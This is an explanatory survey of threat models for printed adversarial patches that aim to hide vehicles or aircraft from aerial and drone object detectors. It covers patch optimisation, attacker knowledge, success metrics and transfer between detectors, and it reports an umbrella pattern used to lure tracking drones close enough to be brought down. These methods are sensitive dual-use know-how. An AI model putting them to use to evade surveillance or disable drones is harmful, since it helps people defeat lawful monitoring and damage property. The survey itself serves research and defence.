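# Threat models for printed-patch attacks on aerial surveillance and drone-based detection

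## Aerial detection, printed patches and the parts of a threat model

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose colours someone has optimised to make a computer-vision model err. A printed patch is one that exists as a physical object, such as a sheet of paper on the roof of a car. For aerial surveillance, the question is whether a printed patch can make the software that scans overhead photographs miss the vehicle or aircraft underneath.

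The threat a printed patch poses depends a good deal on the attacker. Someone who has a copy of the detection software and can test patterns on it repeatedly is in a different position from someone who can only print a patch and guess whether it will work. A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and researchers judge an attack or a defence under it. Two experiments with nearly the same patch can support quite different conclusions if their threat models differ.

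### From the camera to the person who acts

The camera may be mounted on a satellite, on a drone or high on a building. *ARMOR* (2026), a proposal for training aerial detectors to withstand attacks, mainly considers a fixed camera monitoring street traffic from above. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues had in mind drones looking for military equipment.

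Satellite images are often far too large for a detector to process at once. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the IKONOS satellite, whose images can span 11.3 km at less than a metre per pixel, which is more than 11,000 pixels across. The software therefore first cuts each image into tiles. Adhikari and colleagues used tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

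Each tile goes to the detector, a neural network, which is a long calculation whose constants (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. The detector gives a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, whereas an image classifier gives one label for a whole picture. Most of the aerial patch studies attack detectors from the YOLO family, which produce all their boxes in a single pass. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how the second version of YOLO works. The network reduces the picture to a grid 32 times coarser in each direction and computes five candidate boxes for every cell. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the box contains an object) and a separate score for each class of object. A picture 1,024 pixels square produces 5,120 candidates,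 most of which contain no object.

The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used an objectness threshold of 0.5 for its car detector, and Adhikari and colleagues used 0.4. A second filter removes boxes that overlap a stronger box too closely, so that each car yields one detection. If the user lowers the threshold, the detector reports more of the real vehicles but also more shadows and skips. Adhikari and colleagues remark that in practice users pick a setting that keeps false alarms down. Even at a precision of 80 per cent, one in five reported detections is false.

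A patch therefore only needs to bring the score below the threshold, not to zero. Adhikari and colleagues show a picture of parked fighter jets into which they pasted patches of random noise. The detector still reports all but one of the jets, with scores between 0.45 and 0.78, and misses the one that scores 0.23. With optimised patches in place of the noise, no jet scores above 0.14 and the detector reports none of them.

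The last part of the system is the person or program that receives the detections. Adhikari and colleagues describe a human operator who uses the detections as cues for a closer look, confirming or rejecting each one. They thought this could cut the work of manual inspection by several orders of magnitude. Detections from a traffic camera might instead go to a counting program, with nobody looking at the pictures.

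The patch works because this arrangement treats false alarms and missed vehicles differently. The operator sees a false alarm and can reject it, but a vehicle that scores below the threshold is never flagged, so the operator has no particular reason to open that part of the image. The patch can therefore be obvious to the human eye, provided nobody looks there. However, Adhikari and colleagues' 2020 account was partly a prediction that image analysis would become more automated in the near future, and it is not evidence of how any given surveillance organisation works now.

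### How a patch is optimised

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of pictures. Patch optimisation uses the same techniques but keeps the parameters fixed and changes only the colours of the patch. A program pastes the current patch into a collection of pictures, runs the detector on them and records the scores. Because the detector is a differentiable calculation, the program can work backwards through it to find which small colour change to each pixel of the patch would lower the scores. It makes those changes and repeats the process many times. Nobody designs the resulting pattern, and it usually doesn't resemble anything recognisable.

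How well a patch hides its target depends on which score it is designed to lower. Thys and colleagues, who wanted to hide people, tried lowering the class score, the objectness score and the product of the two. One of the patches designed to lower the product resembled a teddy bear, and the class "teddy bear" seemed to overpower the class "person" in the output. A surveillance system that mislabels a person in this way still reports an object. Lowering the objectness score alone hid people best. Du and colleagues adapted the method for cars seen from above and aimed to lower the highest objectness score anywhere in the picture. This makes sense because several candidate boxes may cover the same car, and the detector reports the car if even one of them passes its filters.

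A pattern that works on a single stored photograph is of little use to anyone outdoors. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dealt with this by optimising an average. Their formula, put here in slightly simpler notation, is worth a look because it shows where the attacker's assumptions go in:

$$S(p) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X,\; l \in L,\; t \in T} \; \log P\big(y \mid A_{t,l}(p, x)\big)$$

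Here *p* is the patch and *y* is the label the attacker wants the model to output. *A* applies the distortion *t* (a rotation or resizing) to the patch and pastes it at location *l* in picture *x*. The mean is taken over all the pictures, locations and distortions in the collections *X*, *L* and *T*, and the program searches for the patch that maximises *S*. An attacker who wants to hide a car minimises a detector's score instead of maximising the probability of a label, but averages in the same way. This averaging produces a universal patch, a single patch that must work across many objects, images and viewing conditions.

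*X*, *L* and *T* are guesses about what the camera will photograph, from what height and in what light. If the drone flies outside the range the attacker allowed for, the optimisation gives no assurance that the patch will work. For printed patches, the aerial studies also add penalties for colours a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that the second penalty is used because a camera is unlikely to capture such jumps accurately.

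### Changing the image or changing the scene

A digital attack changes the pixels of an image after the camera has captured it. Du and colleagues point out that this requires full access to the images. The attacker must be able to intervene between the camera and the detector. That is an odd attacker to plan for, because someone who can rewrite the file could erase the car from the image instead. Du and colleagues consider digital attacks useful mainly for defence, because they produce examples for adversarial training, in which developers train a detector on attacked images with the correct labels.

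A physical attack changes the scene, so its effect must pass through the camera. The attacker needs access only to the car or the ground beside it, but can't control anything that happens after placing the patch. Wang and colleagues divide the resulting losses in the patch's effectiveness into those caused by devices, such as the printer's colours and camera noise, and those caused by conditions, such as shadow, rotation, changing brightness or objects blocking the view.

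For images taken from above, Czaja and colleagues add haze, cloud and the angle of the satellite to the list. They also note that a satellite returns to the same spot every few days, so a single unchanging patch has to work on a series of pictures in which the vegetation, weather and sun all differ. They rule out attacks that alter every pixel of an image very slightly, which are common in the laboratory, because nobody can do that to several kilometres of countryside. A practical attack has to concentrate on a few small regions, so it has to be something like a patch.

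A good deal of the literature falls between the two definitions and is easy to misclassify. Researchers assume a physical attacker and allow for rotation and lighting when optimising the patch, but then measure its effect by pasting it into stored photographs. Czaja and colleagues and Adhikari and colleagues both did this. Neither group printed its patches, so both tested a digital attack as a stand-in for a physical one, as they openly acknowledge. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed version to have a similar effect because others had tried printed patches against person detectors at ground level. Experiments of this kind are decent evidence that a harmful pattern exists for a given detector, but much weaker evidence that the pattern still works after the changes introduced by printing, the atmosphere and the camera lens.

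The vocabulary of printed-patch attacks comes from early papers, which attacked models that are now old. In 2017 Brown and colleagues, at Google, put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, and a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" with 99 per cent. They did not expect such a patch to affect a detector's results for the rest of the picture. According to Adhikari and colleagues, *DPatch* (2018) attacked detectors by altering a fixed block of pixels in the corner of the image, which cannot be done with a printed patch. In 2019 Thys and colleagues hid a person from the detector YOLOv2 behind a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square. Work on overhead images had begun in 2018, when Czaja and colleagues attacked classifiers of satellite scenes in what was, as far as they knew, the first such study of images in visible light. Adhikari and colleagues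 turned to aircraft detection in 2020. Du and colleagues then printed patches for real cars and photographed them from a drone and from the balcony of a tall building. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reported further physical tests.

### The four parts of a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the nearest thing to an official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A printed patch is an evasion attack because it is used at deployment, after training is over; tampering with the training data is called poisoning. The attacker's goal is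 an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but gives the answers the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues also have a heading for physically realisable attacks, and they rate detectors as harder targets than classifiers because the attacker has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes at once.

One capability in their list, testing data control, fits printed patches only loosely. It is the power to alter a deployed model's inputs, and an attacker with a printed patch can do this only indirectly, through how the patch appears in the camera's image.

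The aerial papers add a heading for strategy, which the NIST scheme lacks. Du and colleagues' version is a convenient example.

| Part | What it states | The answer in Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome the attacker wants | Keep a car detector from reporting the cars in one chosen place, in varying conditions |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the detector | Everything, including its parameters and in some cases its training data |
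| Capabilities | What the attacker can do, and to what | Optimise patches on a computer, print them, and place them on or around cars |
| Strategy | How the attacker uses the rest to reach the goal | Optimise the patch so that the highest objectness score falls |

Five years later, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) defines the same four parts in nearly the same way, again for a YOLO detector that the attacker knows completely. In *ARMOR*, the attacker is a driver who wants only their own car to go unreported and puts the patch on its roof.

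Reading a paper's method alongside its threat model can reveal assumptions that the threat model omits. Du and colleagues do not list aerial photography among the attacker's capabilities, yet they optimised their patches on overhead photographs of the places they then attacked, 780 taken from the tenth floor of a building and 500 from a drone. Anyone using the same method would need to obtain similar photographs.

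Most of the disagreement in this field is about the knowledge part of the threat model, which is described using three terms. White-box access is full knowledge of the target detector, including its parameters, which allows a program to work backwards from a score to the colours of a patch. Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of any defences the owner has added. Query access is the ability to submit images to the target detector and see its outputs, but not its inner workings, as a customer of a cloud service can. A transfer attack is one that the attacker builds on one model and uses against another that they can neither inspect nor query. Brown and colleagues tried this by optimising their toaster patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth.

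The older labels are less dependable. Wang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the model but may query it, while Vassilev and colleagues use it for one who has little or no knowledge of the model and may or may not be able to query it. They also use "transfer" more loosely than the definition above, since some of the attacks they include under it involve querying the target to train the stand-in. *ARMOR* describes its transfer attacker as traditionally "grey-box" and as lacking knowledge of the defence. The label "transfer" alone therefore doesn't show whether a detector that withstood such an attack faced someone who knew a good deal about it or almost nothing.

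## What the attacker wants and how success is counted

The attacker's goal is as important as the attacker's knowledge for interpreting a result. A detector can fail in several ways, and only some of them help a driver keep a car unnoticed.

### Hiding, decoys, wrong labels and lost tracks

Most of the aerial work described so far is about hiding an object. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a proposed defence, calls this a false-negative attack, meaning that the detector fails to report a real object. The attacker in its threat model may put the patch over the object, close to it or far away, but a person must still be able to recognise the object, so covering a whole car with a sheet is not allowed.

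An attacker might instead want false positives, which are detections of objects that aren't there. These could waste an analyst's time or inflate a vehicle count. The attacker might also want to change an object's class, so that the detector draws an accurate box around a truck but mislabels it. *ODPure* (2026) defines these outcomes for backdoors, which are faults that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. The definitions work equally well for patches.

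A truck labelled "building" is hidden from an analyst who has asked only for trucks, but not from one who reviews every box. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023), which covers laser-based detectors in self-driving cars, describes a change of class as a disappearance combined with an appearance. An attacker can't change an object's class if the detector has only one. Hartnett and colleagues attacked four detectors in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, and they had tuned one of them to a single class, a type of military utility vehicle.

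Systems that process video also use a tracker, a program that links detections from successive frames and gives each object an identity number. An attacker can mislead the tracker even when the detector reports the car in every frame. For example, if a car gets a new number after passing another car, the record shows two short journeys by different cars, and nobody can tell from it where the first car went. *PapMOT* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on trackers for measuring only identity errors and proposes measures that also count detection errors.

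### A patch that gives away its carrier

*DPatch* aimed for a patch that the detector would report while missing everything else in the picture. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the detector often reported such a patch with high confidence but went on reporting the other objects too. They suspected that the cause was DPatch's optimisation target, which rewards the patch for being recognised and, once it is, gives little further reward for suppressing anything else. They instead optimised their patch to increase the detector's error on the real objects. They printed it on ordinary paper and put it in front of a webcam, where it hid objects that it didn't overlap, though its effect was generally weaker on objects further away.

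Hartnett and colleagues used Lee and Kolter's method against overhead detectors. In digital tests, their patches produced many false boxes in and around the patch, and in some images they also suppressed detections of real vehicles elsewhere. They point out that putting such a patch on the vehicle it is supposed to hide would make no practical sense. Even if the detector lost the vehicle, it would report several false objects in the same place, and the operator would look straight at the car.

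The same pattern on the ground some distance away could in principle hide a vehicle or act as a decoy. Hartnett and colleagues tried patches on the ground, but they also attached some to their Jeep so that it could carry them past many different backgrounds. This was a convenient way to test whether the pattern still produced false boxes outdoors, but it is a poor test of a patch designed to hide whatever carries it. That limitation matters when comparing their trials with those of Du and colleagues.

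### Mean average precision

Researchers usually score a detector by mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, they first identify the correct boxes, which are those that have the right label and overlap the object's true box enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and commonly require at least 0.5.

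Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both change with the confidence threshold, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Average precision is the area under this curve, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write as a sum over the steps:

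$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_i (R_{i+1} - R_i)\,P_{i+1}$$

Here *R* is recall and *P* is precision. The mean over all classes of object gives mAP.

A missed car lowers this number, but so does a false box, a wrong label or a box in slightly the wrong place. *RPATTACK* (2021) therefore treats lowering mAP as a much easier task than hiding every object. Hartnett and colleagues' digital results contain a striking example. Their larger patch cut the mAP of the single-class detector from 0.71 to 0.02, which looks like a complete success. Average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector was still drawing boxes around nearly as many vehicles as before, among a great many false ones. (The recall figure allows up to 100 boxes per picture, so some of those vehicles may have had scores too low for a user to see them.)

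*BadDet+* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for backdoors. Judged by mAP alone, an earlier attack would seem to have succeeded almost completely against two detectors. It reduced mAP to 4.89 out of 100 on the first and 0.19 on the second, but it made the object disappear in only 29 per cent of cases on the first, compared with 98 per cent on the second.

The user's settings also affect the mAP. Without a patch, Lee and Kolter's detector had an mAP of 55.4 per cent at a confidence threshold of 0.001 and 40.9 per cent at 0.5. Comparing a clean detector at one setting with an attacked detector at another would therefore be meaningless.

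Mean average precision (mAP) suits an attacker who wants to make the detector's output useless, or a developer who wants one figure for overall damage. It is better to count misses and false alarms separately when the attacker wants to hide objects or create decoys. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, reports both alongside mAP. Its patch caused the detector to miss 41 per cent of the objects and produce about one false alarm per image.

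### Attack success rate

For hiding attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is the number of objects the detector misses with the patch in place, divided by the number that were available to hide. Both counts need to be defined carefully.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) counts a vehicle as available only if the detector finds it in the clean picture, with a confidence and an overlap of at least 0.5. If the detector finds no vehicles there, the paper leaves the success rate undefined. Counting every vehicle would treat those the detector misses anyway as successes for the patch, which would inflate the success rate most for the worst detectors.

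The success rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Cao and colleagues, who study pedestrian detection by self-driving cars, object to the usual requirement that a detected box have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. A patch can break one good box into several partial ones, or leave a single box around the pedestrian's upper body. If none of these boxes meets the threshold, the attack is counted as a success, though the car would presumably still brake. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rule under which an attack succeeds only if no box touches the person. Their objection applies at least as well to aerial images, since a box around half a car is enough to direct an analyst to the right spot.

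In one test, a patch optimised on YOLOv2 had a standard success rate of 52 per cent against YOLOv3 and 36 per cent under the stricter rule. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the standard rate counts people, while the stricter one counts images and treats an image as a success if even one person in it goes undetected. For that reason, the supposedly stricter rate was higher in some other tests.

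Whether success is counted per object or per image can matter more than the overlap rule. *DETOUR* (2026), another backdoor paper, counts hiding a class as a success only if the detector finds no objects of that class in the image. If an attack hides nine of the ten cars in a car park, it fails under DETOUR's rule, but counting objects gives a success rate of 90 per cent. Under Cao and colleagues' rule it succeeds, and would even if it had hidden only one car. None of these results shows whether a particular driver's car was hidden unless the researcher also records which cars were.

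Other goals need different numerators. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) counts a change of class only if the original object disappears from the output and the intended class appears. The numerator is the number of false boxes for a decoy attack and the number of identity switches for an attack on a tracker.

### Measures based on the objectness score

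Du and colleagues wanted to see directly what a patch does to the objectness score, so they defined three measures of their own. The first, average objectness reduction rate (AORR), is for digital tests, where the researcher can run the detector on the same picture with and without the patch. If car *i* scores $s_i$ without the patch and $\tilde{s}_i$ with it, then for *n* cars

$$\mathrm{AORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i - \tilde{s}_i}{s_i}$$

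An AORR of 0.4 means that the patch takes away 40 per cent of a car's score on average.

Outdoors nobody can photograph the same instant twice. Du and colleagues filmed each car once with a patch and once without, and compared the two videos. The objectness score ratio (OSR) is the car's mean score in the first video divided by its mean score in the second, so a lower ratio means a stronger effect. The normalised detection rate (NDR) uses a threshold *τ*:

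$$\mathrm{NDR}_\tau = \frac{\text{share of frames with the patch in which the car scores at least } \tau}{\text{share of frames without the patch in which it scores at least } \tau}$$

All three measures suit only hiding attacks, because they cover only the cars that carry the patch and do not count false boxes elsewhere. AORR and OSR are useful for comparing patches because they measure an effect even when the detector still reports the car. NDR is closer to what the system's user would notice, if *τ* is the threshold the user works with.

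### The size-matched control

A patch covers part of the car, and this can confuse a detector whatever the pattern. To separate the two effects, researchers use a size-matched control, which is a non-adversarial object of the same size in the same position. Net success is then the raw attack success rate minus the rate for the control:

$$\text{net} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{patch}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

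Even a patch that has not been optimised can greatly reduce detection by covering part of the picture. As a control, Hartnett and colleagues pasted patches of random colours into their test pictures. The mAP of their detector for cars in aerial photographs was 0.45 on clean pictures, 0.27 with the larger random patch and zero with the optimised one, so the random patch accounts for two fifths of the loss. Du and colleagues also used random patterns in their digital tests, but their OSR and NDR for real cars compare a patch with no patch, so these figures include any effect a plain sheet of paper would have had.

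The choice of control can change the net success rate. Shrestha and colleagues use the unoptimised design on which they based their patch. Against one model that labels individual pixels as vehicle or background, the patch succeeded in 12.7 per cent of views and the unoptimised design in 0.1 per cent, but a plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2 per cent. Net success is therefore 12.6 percentage points with the unoptimised design as the control and 4.5 with the grey square. An estimate based on a single control is rather fragile, and it would be sensible to test several and subtract the success rate of the most effective.

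The raw rate still matters to the detector's owner because it counts every missed car, whether the pattern or the paper hid it. The net rate, which counts only the misses due to the pattern, is evidence about the threat model. If it is close to zero, the attacker's knowledge of the detector helped very little, and an attacker without that knowledge could have done about as well.

### A worked example

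The numbers in this example are invented. A detector reports a car if the car's objectness score is at least 0.5, and two drivers put the same patch on their car roofs.

| | Score without patch | Score with patch | OSR | Does the detector report the car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Car B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.82 | No |

The patch cuts car A's score by a third and car B's by less than a fifth, for an AORR of 0.26. By OSR, it works better on car A. But the detector still reports car A, while it no longer reports car B, whose score fell by only 0.10. If the user lowers the threshold to 0.4, the detector reports both cars. If the user raises it to 0.7, the patch hides car A, and car B no longer counts as a success because the detector would have missed it even without the patch.

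Averages over a video can hide a similar difference. Suppose car A scores 0.90 in every frame without the patch. With the patch, it might score 0.60 in every frame, or 0.90 in half the frames and 0.30 in the rest. The OSR is 0.67 in both cases, but at a threshold of 0.5 the NDR is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Suppose the detector finds all of 100 cars when their roofs are bare. It misses 30 when the roofs carry patches, a raw success rate of 30 per cent, and 26 when they carry plain sheets of the same size. Net success is the difference, 4 percentage points. A paper that reported only the raw rate would mostly be reporting the effect of covering the roofs rather than the effect of the printed pattern.

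### Missed in a frame, in a pass or by the analyst

Even a net rate with a sensible threshold is usually measured per picture. That may be enough for a satellite that photographs a site once and returns days later. But a drone might film the same car for a minute, and the attacker then needs to avoid detection for the whole pass, the stretch of video in which the car is in view. If the detector would normally find the car in all 100 frames of a pass, an NDR of 0.2 still leaves 20 detections, and the attack fails if a single detection is enough to alert someone. The share of passes with no detection cannot exceed the average share of frames missed per pass, and it may be far smaller.

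Success against the analyst differs from success against the detector. The analyst could notice a brightly coloured square on the car's roof even if the detector missed the car in every frame, or a tired analyst could dismiss a correct detection as another false alarm. To measure this, researchers would have to observe people using a realistic system.

The studies discussed here don't go nearly that far. Du and colleagues count frames, Cao and colleagues count images, and Shrestha and colleagues count views of vehicles. This is probably partly because larger units leave very few data points. Shrestha and colleagues' test set has 2,534 views but only three vehicles, all simulated. Because repeated views of one parked vehicle aren't independent, they calculate uncertainty by vehicle, and the resulting intervals can exclude zero only if the effect holds for all three. Du and colleagues' car-park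 video with patches has 1,084 frames, or about 43 seconds at 25 frames per second, which is only a handful of observations if counted in passes.

More passes would require more money and paperwork. Du and colleagues did not test every combination of lighting and movement, which they attribute to the weather, staff availability and the need for civil aviation approval. A test with analysts would also require the software, thresholds and instructions that a real organisation uses, and an academic group is unlikely to have any of these.

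## What the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the aerial results described so far come from researchers who had a full copy of the detector they attacked. A driver trying to evade a police drone probably doesn't have one. An attacker's knowledge can fall at several levels between a full copy and complete ignorance, and an attacker would acquire each level of knowledge in a different way. The published evidence is much better for some levels than for others.

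### A full copy of the detector

White-box access is easiest when the owner runs a published model unmodified, because the attacker can download the same file. Running an unmodified model is probably uncommon in aerial work. If an organisation trains a published model further on its own overhead images, the parameters change, and the attacker needs the organisation's copy.

An insider could copy the detector's model file and would probably also know the confidence threshold and any defences. Someone who recovers a crashed drone gets the detector only if it runs on board, not if the drone sends video to a computer on the ground.

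The attacker could also buy the same product and take it apart. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who does this in *FlyTrap*, a study of drones that automatically follow a person. They call this feasible and cite earlier work on reverse engineering, but they don't report extracting a model from any of the commercial drones they flew. Extraction may be easy for some products. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41 per cent of those using machine learning did not protect their models. A phone app is a much easier target than a military computer, though. A well-resourced attacker could plausibly get a full copy of a surveillance detector, but neither source documents anyone doing so to build a patch against it.

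### The base model or the training data

Developers often start from a published base model and train it further on their own images. An attacker might learn which base model they used from a product's documentation or a licence notice, and could then train a stand-in for the detector. If the developer used a public collection of aerial images, the attacker can train on the same collection to make the stand-in more similar to the detector.

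Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) tested roughly this position in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*. They optimised a patch to hide cars from the small version of YOLOv5, which has 7.2 million parameters, then used it against three other detectors. All four were trained on VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. The success rates count only cars that the detector found without the patch.

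| Detector under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Small YOLOv5, the one used to make the patch | 78.1% |
| Small YOLOv5, trained from different starting parameters | 75.7% |
| Large YOLOv5 (46.5 million parameters), trained from scratch | 69.0% |
| Large YOLOv5, trained from a general-purpose base model | 79.0% |

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas consider none of these differences significant. They suspect that the patch transferred because the later layers, which turn image features into boxes, have a similar design in both sizes of YOLOv5. On this evidence, an attacker who knows the model family and the training images loses little by not having the exact parameters. Most of the effect also seems to come from the pattern, since a patch of random noise cut the small detector's average precision for cars from 0.87 to 0.70, while the optimised patch cut it to 0.27.

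The attacker in Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas's experiment knew a lot about the target, including its detector family, and trained on the same images as its owner. The paper's stated threat model goes further, giving the attacker complete access to the target. The researchers also excluded the smallest objects, which had no room for a patch, and tested only stored images. They left other detector families and printed patches to future work.

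### Query access

An attacker with query access submits an image, looks at the output, changes the image slightly and keeps the change if the detector's confidence score falls. This requires many submissions but no access to the model's parameters. It works best if the system returns confidence scores. If the system returns only its final answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt and has to search for the point at which the detector stops reporting the object.

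*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) cites published attacks on image classifiers with success rates of over 95 per cent using fewer than 1,000 queries. It also describes direct tests on commercial cloud services, where the attacks were less effective, and attributes the earlier figures to several common experimental mistakes. Cloud services accept images from the public, but surveillance systems generally don't, so a threat model that relies on queries should specify who could make them.

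Any customer of a company that sells image analysis over the internet could submit doctored pictures, and an analyst inside a surveillance organisation might be able to do so too. Someone who buys the same product as the target uses can run it as often as they like with nobody watching, although their copy may be a different version or use a different threshold.

An outsider attacking a police or military system can query the detector only by driving past the camera, and the only feedback is whether anyone turns up. At one pass a day, 1,000 queries would take nearly three years. With a satellite that returns every three days, they would take more than eight years, and by then someone might well have noticed the changing patches on the car's roof. Results from cloud services are therefore relevant to the customer, the insider and the purchaser, but hardly at all to such an outsider.

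### A similar model

This leaves the transfer attack as the realistic option for most outsiders. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on it for aerial images. The study optimised a patch on each of ten aircraft detectors, then tried every patch on all ten. Seven of the detectors are YOLO models, including five sizes of YOLOv5 from "n" (the smallest) to "x" (the largest). The other three are SSD, a detector built on the Swin Transformer (a newer kind of network), and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the picture and then examines each one.

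The figures below are for patches pasted onto the aircraft in stored images. They give the detector's remaining average precision, with its results on the clean images counted as 100 per cent, so a lower figure means a more harmful patch. The noise patch is a size-matched control.

| Detector under attack | Noise patch | Patch made on this detector | Most harmful of the nine transferred patches | Least harmful |
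|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 66.1 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 75.4 | 84.7 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 92.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 68.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |

Lian and colleagues report that, without access to the target detector, a patch caused a drop up to 85.48 percentage points larger than a noise patch did. That figure comes from one pairing, the YOLOv5x patch against YOLOv2, the weakest detector in the benchmark. Against the Swin Transformer, the same patch caused a drop only about five points larger than noise did. An attacker who relied on the 85-point figure without knowing which detector was in use would take a considerable risk.

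Within the YOLOv5 family, the benchmark's results match those of Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas. A patch made on the small version reduced the large version to 74.1 per cent, close to the 72.1 per cent produced by the large version's own patch. Results between families are erratic. Of the ten patches, the one made on the Swin Transformer was the most harmful against Faster R-CNN and the least harmful against YOLOv2.

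The attacker in this benchmark also knows more than the word "transfer" suggests. Lian and colleagues optimised their patches on different images from those used for training, which is realistic. But they trained all ten detectors on the same public collection, DOTA, so the stand-in and the target learned from the same images. An owner who trains on private images would probably be harder to attack this way, though the benchmark can't show how much harder. Average precision is also only a rough measure of how well a patch hides an object.

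### An umbrella against closed commercial drones

Attacks on finished products whose makers do not publish the model are rarer. Xie and colleagues carried out one such attack, on drones that track a person selected by the operator. The drones follow at a constant distance, which they estimate from the size of the box around the person. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away. The attacker can then catch the drone with a net or knock it out of the air. The attack does not hide anyone from a detector that scans a whole scene.

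The study begins with white-box access to four open tracking models and also tests whether patterns made for one model work on the others. Its digital tests measure the share of video frames in which the box shrinks as intended, averaged over thresholds from lenient to strict. Patterns tailored to keep working as the drone approaches averaged 53.6 per cent on the model they were made for and 4.0 per cent on the others, while simpler patterns averaged 33.9 and 13.1 per cent respectively. Tailoring the pattern more closely to one model thus made it less effective against the others, a trade-off that Xie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

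The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing what tracking software the drones used. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, roughly the range of a net gun, on six flights. On three of those it came within 6 metres, but it never came close enough to hit. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 normally follow at about 2 metres. The attacker brought down the Neo on six of its ten flights and the X1 on eight.

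This is good evidence that a pattern made on an open model can affect a closed product outdoors. The rates are imprecise, since six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. It is also unclear how much the attacker's knowledge of the open model contributed. The umbrella that worked shows a shape resembling a standing person, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it transferred because of this resemblance. In the digital tests, that pattern scored 42.0 per cent on the model it was made on, while ordinary photographs of people scored 46.3 per cent on the same model. The main flight results don't include an umbrella with a photograph on it, which would have been a useful control.

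Xie and colleagues suspect that their other umbrellas failed because they designed them using an older kind of network, and they cite research in which patterns made using transformers transferred better. In Lian and colleagues' tests, however, the Swin Transformer patch had little effect on most of the YOLO models, so their results don't support this as a general rule for aerial detectors.

Buying the drone gave Xie and colleagues a form of query access even though its software was closed, because they could test different umbrellas and keep the one that worked. The target of a stalker's drone would have some of the same access, because they can see whether the drone is coming closer. Someone trying to hide from an overhead detector gets no such feedback about whether it has detected them.

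### What the attacker can't find out

Apruzzese and colleagues call machine-learning systems of this kind "invisible", meaning that the people whose behaviour they analyse can't readily see them operating. Those people may get some feedback, but it may be late and other systems may have influenced it. They may not know whether, when or why anything happened.

If no police car arrives, a driver with a patch on the roof cannot tell whether the patch worked. There may have been no drone overhead, or the detector may have been off. An analyst may also have taken a correct detection for a false alarm, or recognised the car and decided to keep watching it. An attacker could rehearse with their own drone and a downloaded detector, but that only shows whether the patch works on that detector.

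Some gaps in the attacker's knowledge matter more than others. If the owner uses the same family of detector with newly trained parameters, the YOLOv5 results suggest that the patch may well still work. If the owner uses a different family, the benchmark suggests that the patch may do little more than a patch of noise. The threshold matters when the patch lowers the score only modestly. If a person is watching the video with no detector running, the patch only makes the car easier to spot.

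An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can still cover the vehicle or paint it, as some people have painted trucks.

### The worst-case argument for white-box access

Most of the literature assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the detector, even though few real attackers may have one. The usual justification is a worst-case argument that owners should judge a detector by how well it withstands an attacker who knows everything about it. This argument depends on several premises, some of which are weaker than others.

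The argument starts from the fact that the owner can't know in advance who will attack or what they will know. Even Apruzzese and colleagues, who criticize much white-box research, accept that nobody can rule out a powerful future adversary.

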